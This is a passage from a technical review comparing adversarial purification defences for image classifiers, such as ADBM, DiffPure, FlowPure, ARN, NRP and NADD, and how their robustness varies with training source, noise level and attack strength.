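Most of ADBM's accuracy under unseen attacks comes from adding noise and removing it with a model of clean photographs. DiffPure does this without training on any attacks, and it already had most of the robustness that makes ADBM seem to generalise extremely well compared with adversarial training. Fine-tuning added 5.5 points on the norm ADBM had trained on, and 5.3 and 2.5 points on the two it hadn't. The improvement therefore carries over to other norms, but it accounts for only about a tenth of ADBM's accuracy on L1 and less on L2.

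Li and colleagues found similar gains on other datasets. Averaged over the three norms, ADBM beat DiffPure by 5.2 points on SVHN, 3.8 on Tiny-ImageNet and 3.0 on ImageNet-100. The last two are smaller versions of ImageNet. ADBM also worked with classifiers that were not used in its training. An ADBM trained with one CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 52.9% when placed in front of another, almost the same as the 53.1% for an ADBM trained with the second classifier. In front of a vision transformer, a different type of network, the ADBM trained with another classifier averaged 43.2%, compared with 45.1% for one trained with the transformer and 39.5% for DiffPure.

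DiffPure can also gain robustness by adding more noise. In Li and colleagues' tests, raising the number of noising steps from 100 to 130 increased its accuracy under L-infinity attack from 42.16% to 47.85%, slightly above ADBM's, but lowered its clean accuracy to 89.84%. So on L-infinity attacks, which ADBM was trained on, its advantage over DiffPure is about two points of clean accuracy at similar robustness.

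### A retest with the opposite result

Collaert and colleagues fine-tuned their own copies of ADBM, using Li and colleagues' published configuration, and found them less robust than DiffPure. The strongest attack they used was DiffHammer.

| Test | ADBM | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.93% | 89.99% |
| CIFAR-10, BPDA | 65.25% | 71.74% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffHammer | 32.35% | 40.64% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 64.76% | 61.65% |
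| CIFAR-100, BPDA | 23.52% | 35.52% |
| CIFAR-100, DiffHammer | 7.13% | 15.87% |

ADBM did better on clean images, so part of the gap may come from the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Collaert and colleagues also tested DiffPure with less noise. With 80 noising steps it scored 91.61% on clean images and 35.25% under DiffHammer, and with 50 it scored 93.51% and 17.83%. Interpolating linearly between those results gives about 32% under DiffHammer at ADBM's clean accuracy, almost exactly ADBM's score. On CIFAR-10, ADBM was therefore about as good as DiffPure with slightly less noise. On CIFAR-100 it was clearly worse, since DiffPure with 80 steps had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 65.30%, and also did better under DiffHammer, at 13.08%.

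DiffPure also used a sampler that adds fresh noise at every reverse step, while ADBM used DDIM, which adds none after the start. Li and colleagues had used DDIM for both purifiers. In their tests of DiffPure, the noisier sampler improved the result by 4.6 points with 100 reverse steps but not with ten. Collaert and colleagues used ten, so it is hard to say how much the difference in samplers mattered.

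The attack was also less accurate against DiffPure than against ADBM. The attacker computed gradients through five purification steps in both cases, but DiffPure used ten steps and ADBM used five, so the gradients matched ADBM more closely. This would favour DiffPure under DiffHammer, but it probably doesn't fully explain ADBM's worse result, because ADBM also did worse under BPDA, which doesn't use the purifier's gradients.

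Li and colleagues supported their result with tests on four datasets, but they relied mainly on one kind of attack. Collaert and colleagues used a different and possibly stronger attack, but not under equal conditions. Running both attacks on both purifiers, with the same sampler, number of steps and clean accuracy, would settle most of the disagreement. Until then, it is uncertain whether ADBM's adversarial fine-tuning makes DiffPure more robust.

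### Do direct maps collapse?

Li and colleagues also argue that ADBM needs its noise for training to work. Without it, they argue, a model could achieve a tiny loss by returning its input unchanged, because attacked and clean images are so close. Tang and colleagues described this lazy learning in video purifiers. Li and colleagues expect it in earlier diffusion bridges, which connect two sets of images without first adding noise to the attacked one. Their explanation is theoretical, and they don't report an experiment to test it.

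FlowPure, a direct map from attacked to clean images trained by flow matching, did not collapse into returning its input. It raised accuracy under preprocessor-blind PGD on CIFAR-10 to 92.23%, whereas returning the input would have left accuracy at the classifier's own 0.04%. So closeness between attacked and clean images isn't enough to make a direct map collapse. The bridge models that Li and colleagues name might still fail, since FlowPure isn't one of them.

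Noise seems to matter more against an informed attack. Under DiffHammer, the same FlowPure model scored 1.17%, and ADBM scored 32.35%. Even this comparison varies both noise and training, because FlowPure was trained on attacks against the classifier alone and ADBM on attacks through the purifier. Training FlowPure on attacks through the pipeline would separate the two effects, but it would take the computation estimated above unless the attack used a shorter version of the flow.

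### AToP and the weakness of its test

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, reduced the cost by using a single-pass purifier and a one-step attack. Their pipeline first damages the image at random and then has a generative network repair it before classification. They tried three kinds of damage:

- blanking out small patches that cover a quarter of the image;
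- adding Gaussian noise and then blanking out patches;
- doing the second of these four times with different patches, so that the network regenerates every part of the image.

The purifier starts as an existing network for filling in images, either a GAN or an autoencoder. Fine-tuning keeps the network's original loss and adds 0.1 times the classification loss on FGSM examples, with the classifier fixed. In the formula for the classification loss, the attack targets the full pipeline, including the random damage.

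The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the GAN before and after fine-tuning. The FGSM and first PGD tests used BPDA and a budget of 8/255. The last column is for PGD with an L2 budget of 1, averaged over random draws. Both PGD attacks took 20 steps.

| Random damage | Fine-tuned | Clean | FGSM | PGD, L-infinity | PGD, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | No | 93.36% | 16.60% | 0.00% | 15.04% |
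| Patches | Yes | 93.36% | 91.99% | 36.72% | 22.46% |
| Noise and patches | No | 84.18% | 55.08% | 70.90% | 63.09% |
| Noise and patches | Yes | 90.04% | 89.84% | 84.57% | 68.75% |
| Repeated four times | No | 75.98% | 67.97% | 70.70% | 26.17% |
| Repeated four times | Yes | 80.02% | 70.90% | 72.07% | 41.60% |

With patches alone, the purifier defended almost perfectly against FGSM, the attack it was trained on, but stayed weak against PGD under the same norm and budget. Adding noise reduced the gap between the two from 55 points to 5. This supports Lin and colleagues' view that random corruption keeps the purifier from overfitting to one attack. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the patch-only purifier had no such gap, so the problem doesn't appear on every dataset.

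AToP's main result is 72.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, up from 59.57% before fine-tuning. That is much higher than ADBM's 47.7%, but the two figures come from tests of very different strength. Lin and colleagues used AutoAttack with averaging over random draws, on 512 images, and reported 70.64% for DiffPure in the same comparison. Li and colleagues found that even with exact gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure at 62.70%, while 200 steps of PGD with the same averaging reduced it to 42.2%. They suggest that AutoAttack's automatic step size works poorly against random defences. AutoAttack may therefore overstate AToP's robustness too, and the longest PGD test with averaging reported for AToP had 20 steps.

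Lin and colleagues had also hoped to fine-tune a diffusion model. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 144 minutes with a diffusion model and 62 seconds with the GAN. They describe the limitation as computing time, although Li and colleagues cite their work as claiming that AToP is ineffective for diffusion models. ADBM avoids much of that computing time by using a one-step estimate during training.

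Noise accounts for most of AToP's robustness in the L2 test, just as it does for ADBM. Before adversarial fine-tuning, adding noise to the patches raised accuracy from 15.04% to 63.09%. Fine-tuning on attacks aimed at the whole pipeline then added less than six percentage points.

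## Training on several attacks, on feature distortions or on random noise

Attacking the full pipeline makes a purifier's training images more like those an informed attacker would create, but they all still come from PGD or a similar attack. Researchers have also trained purifiers on a mix of several attacks, on images made to distort a network's internal features without using labels, and on random noise instead of attacks.

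### Hiding which attack was used

A purifier trained on a simple mixture of attacks can learn to recognise each attack and apply a separate correction to it. An unseen attack may then get a correction meant for something else. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, tried to prevent this with their adversarial noise removing network, or ARN. An encoder turns the attacked image into a set of features, and a decoder rebuilds the clean image from them. During training, a third network, the attack discriminator, looks at the features and tries to name the attack. The encoder learns to leave it guessing. Its loss for one image is

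L_att = −(1/K) · Σⱼ log pⱼ

where K is the number of training attacks and pⱼ is the probability that the discriminator gives to attack j. With two attacks, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the discriminator gives each a probability of 0.5. If it is 90% sure of one attack, the loss is 1.20.

An encoder could satisfy this loss by discarding the whole image, so ARN also trains on the pixel error of the rebuilt image. A further loss pushes the features from every training attack towards the same bell-shaped distribution. This should make an unfamiliar attack more likely to produce features the decoder can handle.

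Zhou and colleagues trained ARN on clean CIFAR-10 images and two L-infinity attacks, untargeted and targeted PGD, with a budget of 8/255. They trained HGD on the same attacks for comparison. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. JSMA is an attack that changes only the most influential pixels.

| Attack | In training? | HGD | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 89.59% | 91.79% |
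| PGD | Yes | 60.56% | 61.34% |
| Targeted PGD | Yes | 76.97% | 79.57% |
| Carlini-Wagner | No | 86.74% | 88.53% |
| AutoAttack | No | 57.66% | 61.06% |
| JSMA | No | 61.35% | 64.51% |
| PGD, budget 0.05 | No | 42.03% | 50.55% |
| Spatial transform | No | 57.11% | 63.19% |
| Wasserstein | No | 62.33% | 75.83% |

ARN is less than a point better than HGD on untargeted PGD but 13.5 points better on the Wasserstein attack, which is very different from anything in training. We would expect this if the discriminator reduces overfitting. When Zhou and colleagues removed the discriminator's loss, accuracy fell on the unseen attacks they checked.

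The effect is clearer in a test on traffic signs, where Zhou and colleagues trained purifiers on two adversarial patches and tested them on those and two others. APE-GAN's error rates were 8.33% and 5.43% on the training patches, and 21.56% and 24.71% on the new ones. ARN's were 5.46% and 3.74% on the training patches, and 6.90% and 6.03% on the new ones.

The discriminator can remove only what distinguishes the training attacks from one another. If both are forms of PGD, its loss does not penalize the encoder for relying on traces that all PGD images share. More varied training attacks should help, but results are mixed. When Zhou and colleagues replaced targeted PGD with the L2 attack DDN, accuracy on DDN rose from 85.36% to 89.83%, but it fell slightly on every other attack in the table.

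On MNIST, training ARN on PGD and the spatial attack together lowered the error rate under the spatial attack from 9.08% to 6.52%, and under the Wasserstein attack from 25.79% to 16.32%. The error rate under PGD roughly doubled, from 1.85% with PGD-only training to 3.66%, although the paper describes it as remaining at 3.66%.

ARN is less convincing against attackers who know about the defense. BPDA lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 39.5%, and an attack using exact gradients might lower it further. Zhou and colleagues did attack the pipeline directly on MNIST, where targeted PGD with a budget of 0.3 produced an error rate of 58.52%.

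The computing time needed to train on a mixture depends on which attacks it contains. If FlowPure's training alternated between PGD and Carlini-Wagner batches, generating the examples would take about ten days on Collaert and colleagues' graphics card, compared with two for PGD alone. Alternating between L-infinity and L2 PGD would add almost no time. Collaert and colleagues didn't test a mixture, so we don't know how much it would reduce FlowPure's weakness under L2. Whatever the mixture, Zhou and colleagues expect new kinds of attack to require retraining.

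### When one kind of robustness excludes another

Training a model on an additional attack can make it less robust to the others. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting, both between perturbations bounded by different norms and between changes to pixel values and spatial changes.

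This can happen, for example, when each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong clue to its class and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue always equals the class. Each weak clue is 0.04 times the class, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong clue. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.08 can't, but it can reverse the average of every weak clue.

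| Input | Strong clue | Average of each weak clue |
|---|---|---|
| Class +1, clean | +1 | +0.04 |
| Class −1, clean | −1 | −0.04 |
| Class +1 after the L1 attack | −1 | +0.04 |
| Class −1 after the L-infinity attack | −1 | +0.04 |

A classifier can easily resist either attack alone. If it uses only the strong clue, the L-infinity attack doesn't affect it. If it adds up the weak clues, it gets a total of about 400 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 100, and the L1 attack can change that total by only 2. But the last two rows of the table are identical, noise included, so no classifier can tell them apart. Averaged over the two attacks, any classifier is wrong at least half the time.

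A purifier followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, so this limit applies to it too. Keeping the purifier secret wouldn't help, because both attacks depend only on the class. The result depends on the budgets, though. With an L1 budget below 1, the attacker couldn't change the sign of the strong clue, and a classifier that used only that clue would resist both attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh found similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although photographs don't divide as neatly into strong and weak clues. Their CIFAR-10 budgets were 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.84 for L1. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks, so their models may be less robust than reported.

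Classifiers trained for several norms still do poorly on union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a system that chooses among several expert networks for each input. It reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 37.52%. *S2O* (2026) claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of perturbation budgets, with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights.

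A method that chooses an expert for each input can use differences between attacks, whereas ARN is designed to remove them. Removing them may help with unseen attacks, but it also discards information that could help select the right correction for a known attack.

### Attacking features instead of labels

Most attacks push an input towards the nearest wrong class of a particular classifier, so their perturbations depend on that classifier's class boundaries. In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) trained their neural representation purifier (NRP) on perturbations that distort a network's features without using class boundaries. CAFD and JATP later trained on such perturbations too.

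NRP's training attack starts from a randomly perturbed image and changes it, within an L-infinity budget, to distort its features in a middle layer of a VGG network trained on ImageNet. The attack doesn't use labels, so it avoids label leaking.

Naseer and colleagues chose this attack because perturbations that distorted features more also seemed to transfer better between networks. When they ran iterative FGSM for more steps, it fooled a second network less often and distorted features less. With momentum, the distortion did not fall. Their own attack transferred better than either version. Its perturbations, computed with a VGG-16 network, cut Inception v3's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 20.4% for iterative FGSM with momentum and 69.2% without it.

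The purifier's loss combines three terms:

L = 0.005 · L_adv + 0.01 · L_pix + L_feat

L_feat is the average difference between the VGG features of the purified and clean images. L_pix is the L2 pixel error, and L_adv comes from a discriminator that compares purified images with clean ones. Unlike the U-net in HGD, NRP has no direct connection from its input to its output, because Naseer and colleagues worried that such a connection would let the adversarial perturbation through.

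The paper describes this as adversarial training, but the attack targets a fixed VGG network, so the training images don't adapt to the purifier's weaknesses. The training set was small, with 25,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a different collection from the one used to train the classifiers.

NRP transferred well to attacks it had not seen. Naseer and colleagues placed it in front of an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier and tested it against TI-DIM. They computed the attack on several other classifiers together and let it change pixel values by at most 16 brightness levels. It succeeded on 31.9% of images with NRP, compared with 74.5% with APE-GAN, the best earlier purifier in the test, and 82.6% with HGD. When they computed the attack on a single classifier, it succeeded on 47.7% of images without a purifier, 51.8% with HGD and 17.8% with NRP.

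The same purifier worked for other tasks without retraining. An unseen attack reduced the average precision of Mask R-CNN, an object detector, from 59.9% to 8.1%, and NRP restored it to 50.3%. On clean images, NRP lowered average precision to 54.4%.

Naseer and colleagues also trained versions of their purifier on Gaussian noise and on FGSM examples. The version trained to remove Gaussian noise was ineffective against translation-invariant attacks such as TI-DIM. Training on FGSM examples worked somewhat better, and training on their own feature attack worked best. However, unlike DiffPure, the Gaussian version did not add noise to the attacked image before denoising it.

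To simulate an attacker who knew about NRP, Naseer and colleagues trained substitute purifiers with the same data and method, then combined TI-DIM with BPDA. The attack succeeded on 16.1% or 18.8% of images, depending on the substitute. The same kind of attack had succeeded on 17.8% without any knowledge of NRP, so the extra information made almost no difference, and the informed attack was probably a poor one. In the JATP experiments, however, where the attacks used full gradients, adding NRP made adversarially trained classifiers much easier to attack. Training on feature distortions helped NRP handle unfamiliar transferred attacks but did not prepare it for an attack on the purifier itself.

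### Adding noise and removing it

Meng and Chen made an early case for training without attacks in 2017, when they introduced the defence MagNet. They argued that a purifier trained on attacked images may learn only those attacks, whereas a model of clean images doesn't depend on what the attacker does. MagNet used autoencoders trained to rebuild clean images. One autoencoder moved suspicious inputs closer to the clean data, and detectors rejected inputs that were too far from it. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner showed that MagNet was not robust. Training without attacks prevents overfitting to them, but an attacker can still find weaknesses in the model of clean images.

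DiffPure uses a much stronger model of clean images, a diffusion model. It first adds Gaussian noise to mask the attack, mixing it in just as ADBM does. The diffusion model then reverses this process in small steps, each time estimating the noise, removing part of it and adding a little fresh noise. Because the model learned from clean photographs, it tends to produce a clean image.

The method relies on noisy attacked images looking more like noisy clean ones as the noise increases. But *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that the rebuilt image will belong to the original class. With too much noise, a model could turn a noisy image of a cat into a convincing image of a dog.

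### FlowPure's Gaussian variant

Collaert and colleagues trained a version of FlowPure on the same principle, as an ordinary image generator with pure Gaussian noise as the source distribution and clean photographs as the target. This avoided the roughly 50 hours of attack computation that the PGD version needed.

To purify an image x, the Gaussian variant mixes it with Gaussian noise n, which places it partway along the path from noise to photograph:

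x_t* = t* · x + (1 − t*) · n

By default, t* is 0.85. This shrinks a change of 8/255 to about 0.027, less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation of 0.15, so the attack is hard to see in any one pixel value. But over all 3,072 values, the attack's L2 length can be almost ten times that standard deviation, and someone who knew both the photograph and the perturbation could still detect it easily. The noise makes the purifier less sensitive to an arbitrary pattern but doesn't erase the pattern, so an attacker can still search for patterns that survive.

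The model could now follow its learned velocities to t = 1. But that path would be deterministic after the first draw of noise, and Collaert and colleagues expected that to make it easier to attack. Before every step, they therefore add more noise and move the image back to an earlier time:

t_back = 1 − α · (1 − t)

Their setting of α = 1.5 multiplies the noise share, 1 − t, by 1.5. At the first step, t goes back from 0.85 to 0.775, so the noise share rises from 0.15 to 0.225.

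The image has to contain the right amount of noise for its new time. Collaert and colleagues multiply it by η = t_back / t and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The old noise now has a standard deviation of η(1 − t), and since the variances of independent noise add up,

η²(1 − t)² + σ² = (1 − t_back)²

In the example, η is about 0.912 and σ about 0.179. The purifier then takes one step forward, from 0.775 to 0.865, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Over ten steps it uses eleven draws of noise, including the one at the start. Collaert and colleagues did not report results with α = 1, which would switch off the extra noise, so it is unclear how much that noise contributes.

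### What the noise costs

The following table compares FlowPure's PGD-trained and Gaussian versions.

| Test | PGD-trained | Gaussian, average | Gaussian, worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.00% | 89.60% | 74.59% |
| CIFAR-10, BPDA | 13.34% | 73.95% | 46.09% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffHammer | 1.17% | 43.12% | 21.87% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 80.75% | 60.75% | 37.31% |
| CIFAR-100, DiffHammer | 0.38% | 16.06% | 5.33% |

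On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian version loses 6.4 points of standard accuracy and gains about 42 points under DiffHammer. It also becomes unreliable, with about a quarter of clean images getting at least one wrong label in ten submissions. The tradeoff is much worse on CIFAR-100, where it loses 20 points of standard accuracy and gains less than 16.

The user can adjust the trade-off by choosing a different t*, where lower values mean more noise. Collaert and colleagues tried five settings on CIFAR-10.

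| t* | Clean, average | Clean, worst of 10 | Blind PGD, average | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92.65% | 81.89% | 91.29% | 32.44% | 13.15% |
| 0.875 | 91.15% | 78.11% | 90.33% | 40.42% | 19.08% |
| 0.85 | 89.60% | 74.59% | 88.81% | 43.12% | 21.88% |
| 0.825 | 87.51% | 70.48% | 87.06% | 44.35% | 22.72% |
| 0.8 | 85.20% | 65.22% | 84.96% | 43.50% | 21.81% |

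Going from 0.9 to 0.875 lowers standard accuracy by 1.5 points and raises accuracy under DiffHammer by 8. The next reduction lowers standard accuracy by about the same amount but raises accuracy under DiffHammer by only 2.7. Below 0.85, standard accuracy keeps falling, and any gain under DiffHammer is within the variation between runs. Against a blind attacker, the least noisy setting is the best of the five on every measure. The best noise level therefore depends on whether the attacker is likely to know about the purifier.

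The same trade-off applies to DiffPure, but on CIFAR-10 Gaussian FlowPure is slightly more robust at the same standard accuracy. At 91.15% standard accuracy, FlowPure gets 40.42% under DiffHammer, while interpolating between DiffPure's results gives about 36.5%. On CIFAR-100 the difference is less than a percentage point at FlowPure's default setting, so flow matching has no clear advantage there.

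### NADD and larger amounts of noise

Nguyen and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with their noise-amplified diffusion defence, NADD. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 16, far larger than the range of the pixel values. As it removes the noise, it combines each of the diffusion model's steps with a pull towards the input image, so that the result keeps the image's original content.

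Because the input may contain an attack, NADD's target is the input plus a random displacement. The displacement's length lies between two limits, so the target falls in a ring around the input. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, the image stays within the outer limit with high probability. Their lower bound on the probability that the image ends up outside the inner limit is much weaker, at about 0.5% with 38 steps.

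The pull has to stop early. When it continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the purifier rebuilt the attack along with the photograph. In their ablations, Nguyen and colleagues stop it when the noise level falls to 0.585. Stopping at higher noise levels improved robustness to L-infinity attacks but lowered standard accuracy. The stopping point therefore plays much the same role as t* in FlowPure and involves a similar trade-off.

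NADD may still offer a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than DiffPure or Lee and Kim's purifier. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 59.52% under 200 steps of PGD averaged over 20 draws. The published figures under similar attacks are 46.84% for DiffPure and 55.82% for Lee and Kim's purifier, which runs the diffusion process eight times. All three have an accuracy of about 90% on clean images. The best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison scored 66.01% under PGD and 87.51% on clean images.

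NADD's main result is 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, compared with 42.15% for Lee and Kim. But AutoAttack is a weak test of randomised purifiers. On CIFAR-10, NADD's accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack, more than 11 points higher than under PGD. Nguyen and colleagues' main comparisons do not include DiffHammer, so it is too early to say how much of NADD's lead would remain under that attack.

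NADD is also faster. It took 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 graphics card, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight-run purifier.

### Choosing a training source

The best source of training perturbations depends on how much the defender knows about the attacker and how much the attacker is likely to know about the purifier. On CIFAR-10, for example, Gaussian FlowPure kept at least 88.48% average accuracy against every part of AutoAttack under both norms, so it suits defense against an attacker who is unaware of the purifier and whose method the defender doesn't know. The figures below come from different classifiers and tests, so they show what each source can do but can't be used to rank the sources.

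| Expected attacker | Training source | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses L-infinity PGD and doesn't know about the purifier | PGD examples | FlowPure: 92.23% on CIFAR-10 | 10.00% under targeted L2 APGD |
| Uses one of several known attacks and doesn't know about the purifier | A mixture of those attacks | ARN: better than HGD on seen and unseen attacks | Each added attack can weaken protection against the others |
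| Transfers attacks from other classifiers, possibly to several kinds of system | Feature distortions | NRP: cut the success of TI-DIM to 31.9% on ImageNet | Weak when the attacker has the purifier's gradients |
| Uses an unknown attack and doesn't know about the purifier | Gaussian noise, in a small amount | Gaussian FlowPure at t* = 0.9: 91.29% under blind PGD on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy of 92.65%, or 81.89% in the worst of 10 |
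| Knows about the purifier and has its gradients | Gaussian noise, in a larger amount | Gaussian FlowPure at t* = 0.85: 43.12% under DiffHammer on CIFAR-10 | Most attacks still succeed, and adversarial training does better |
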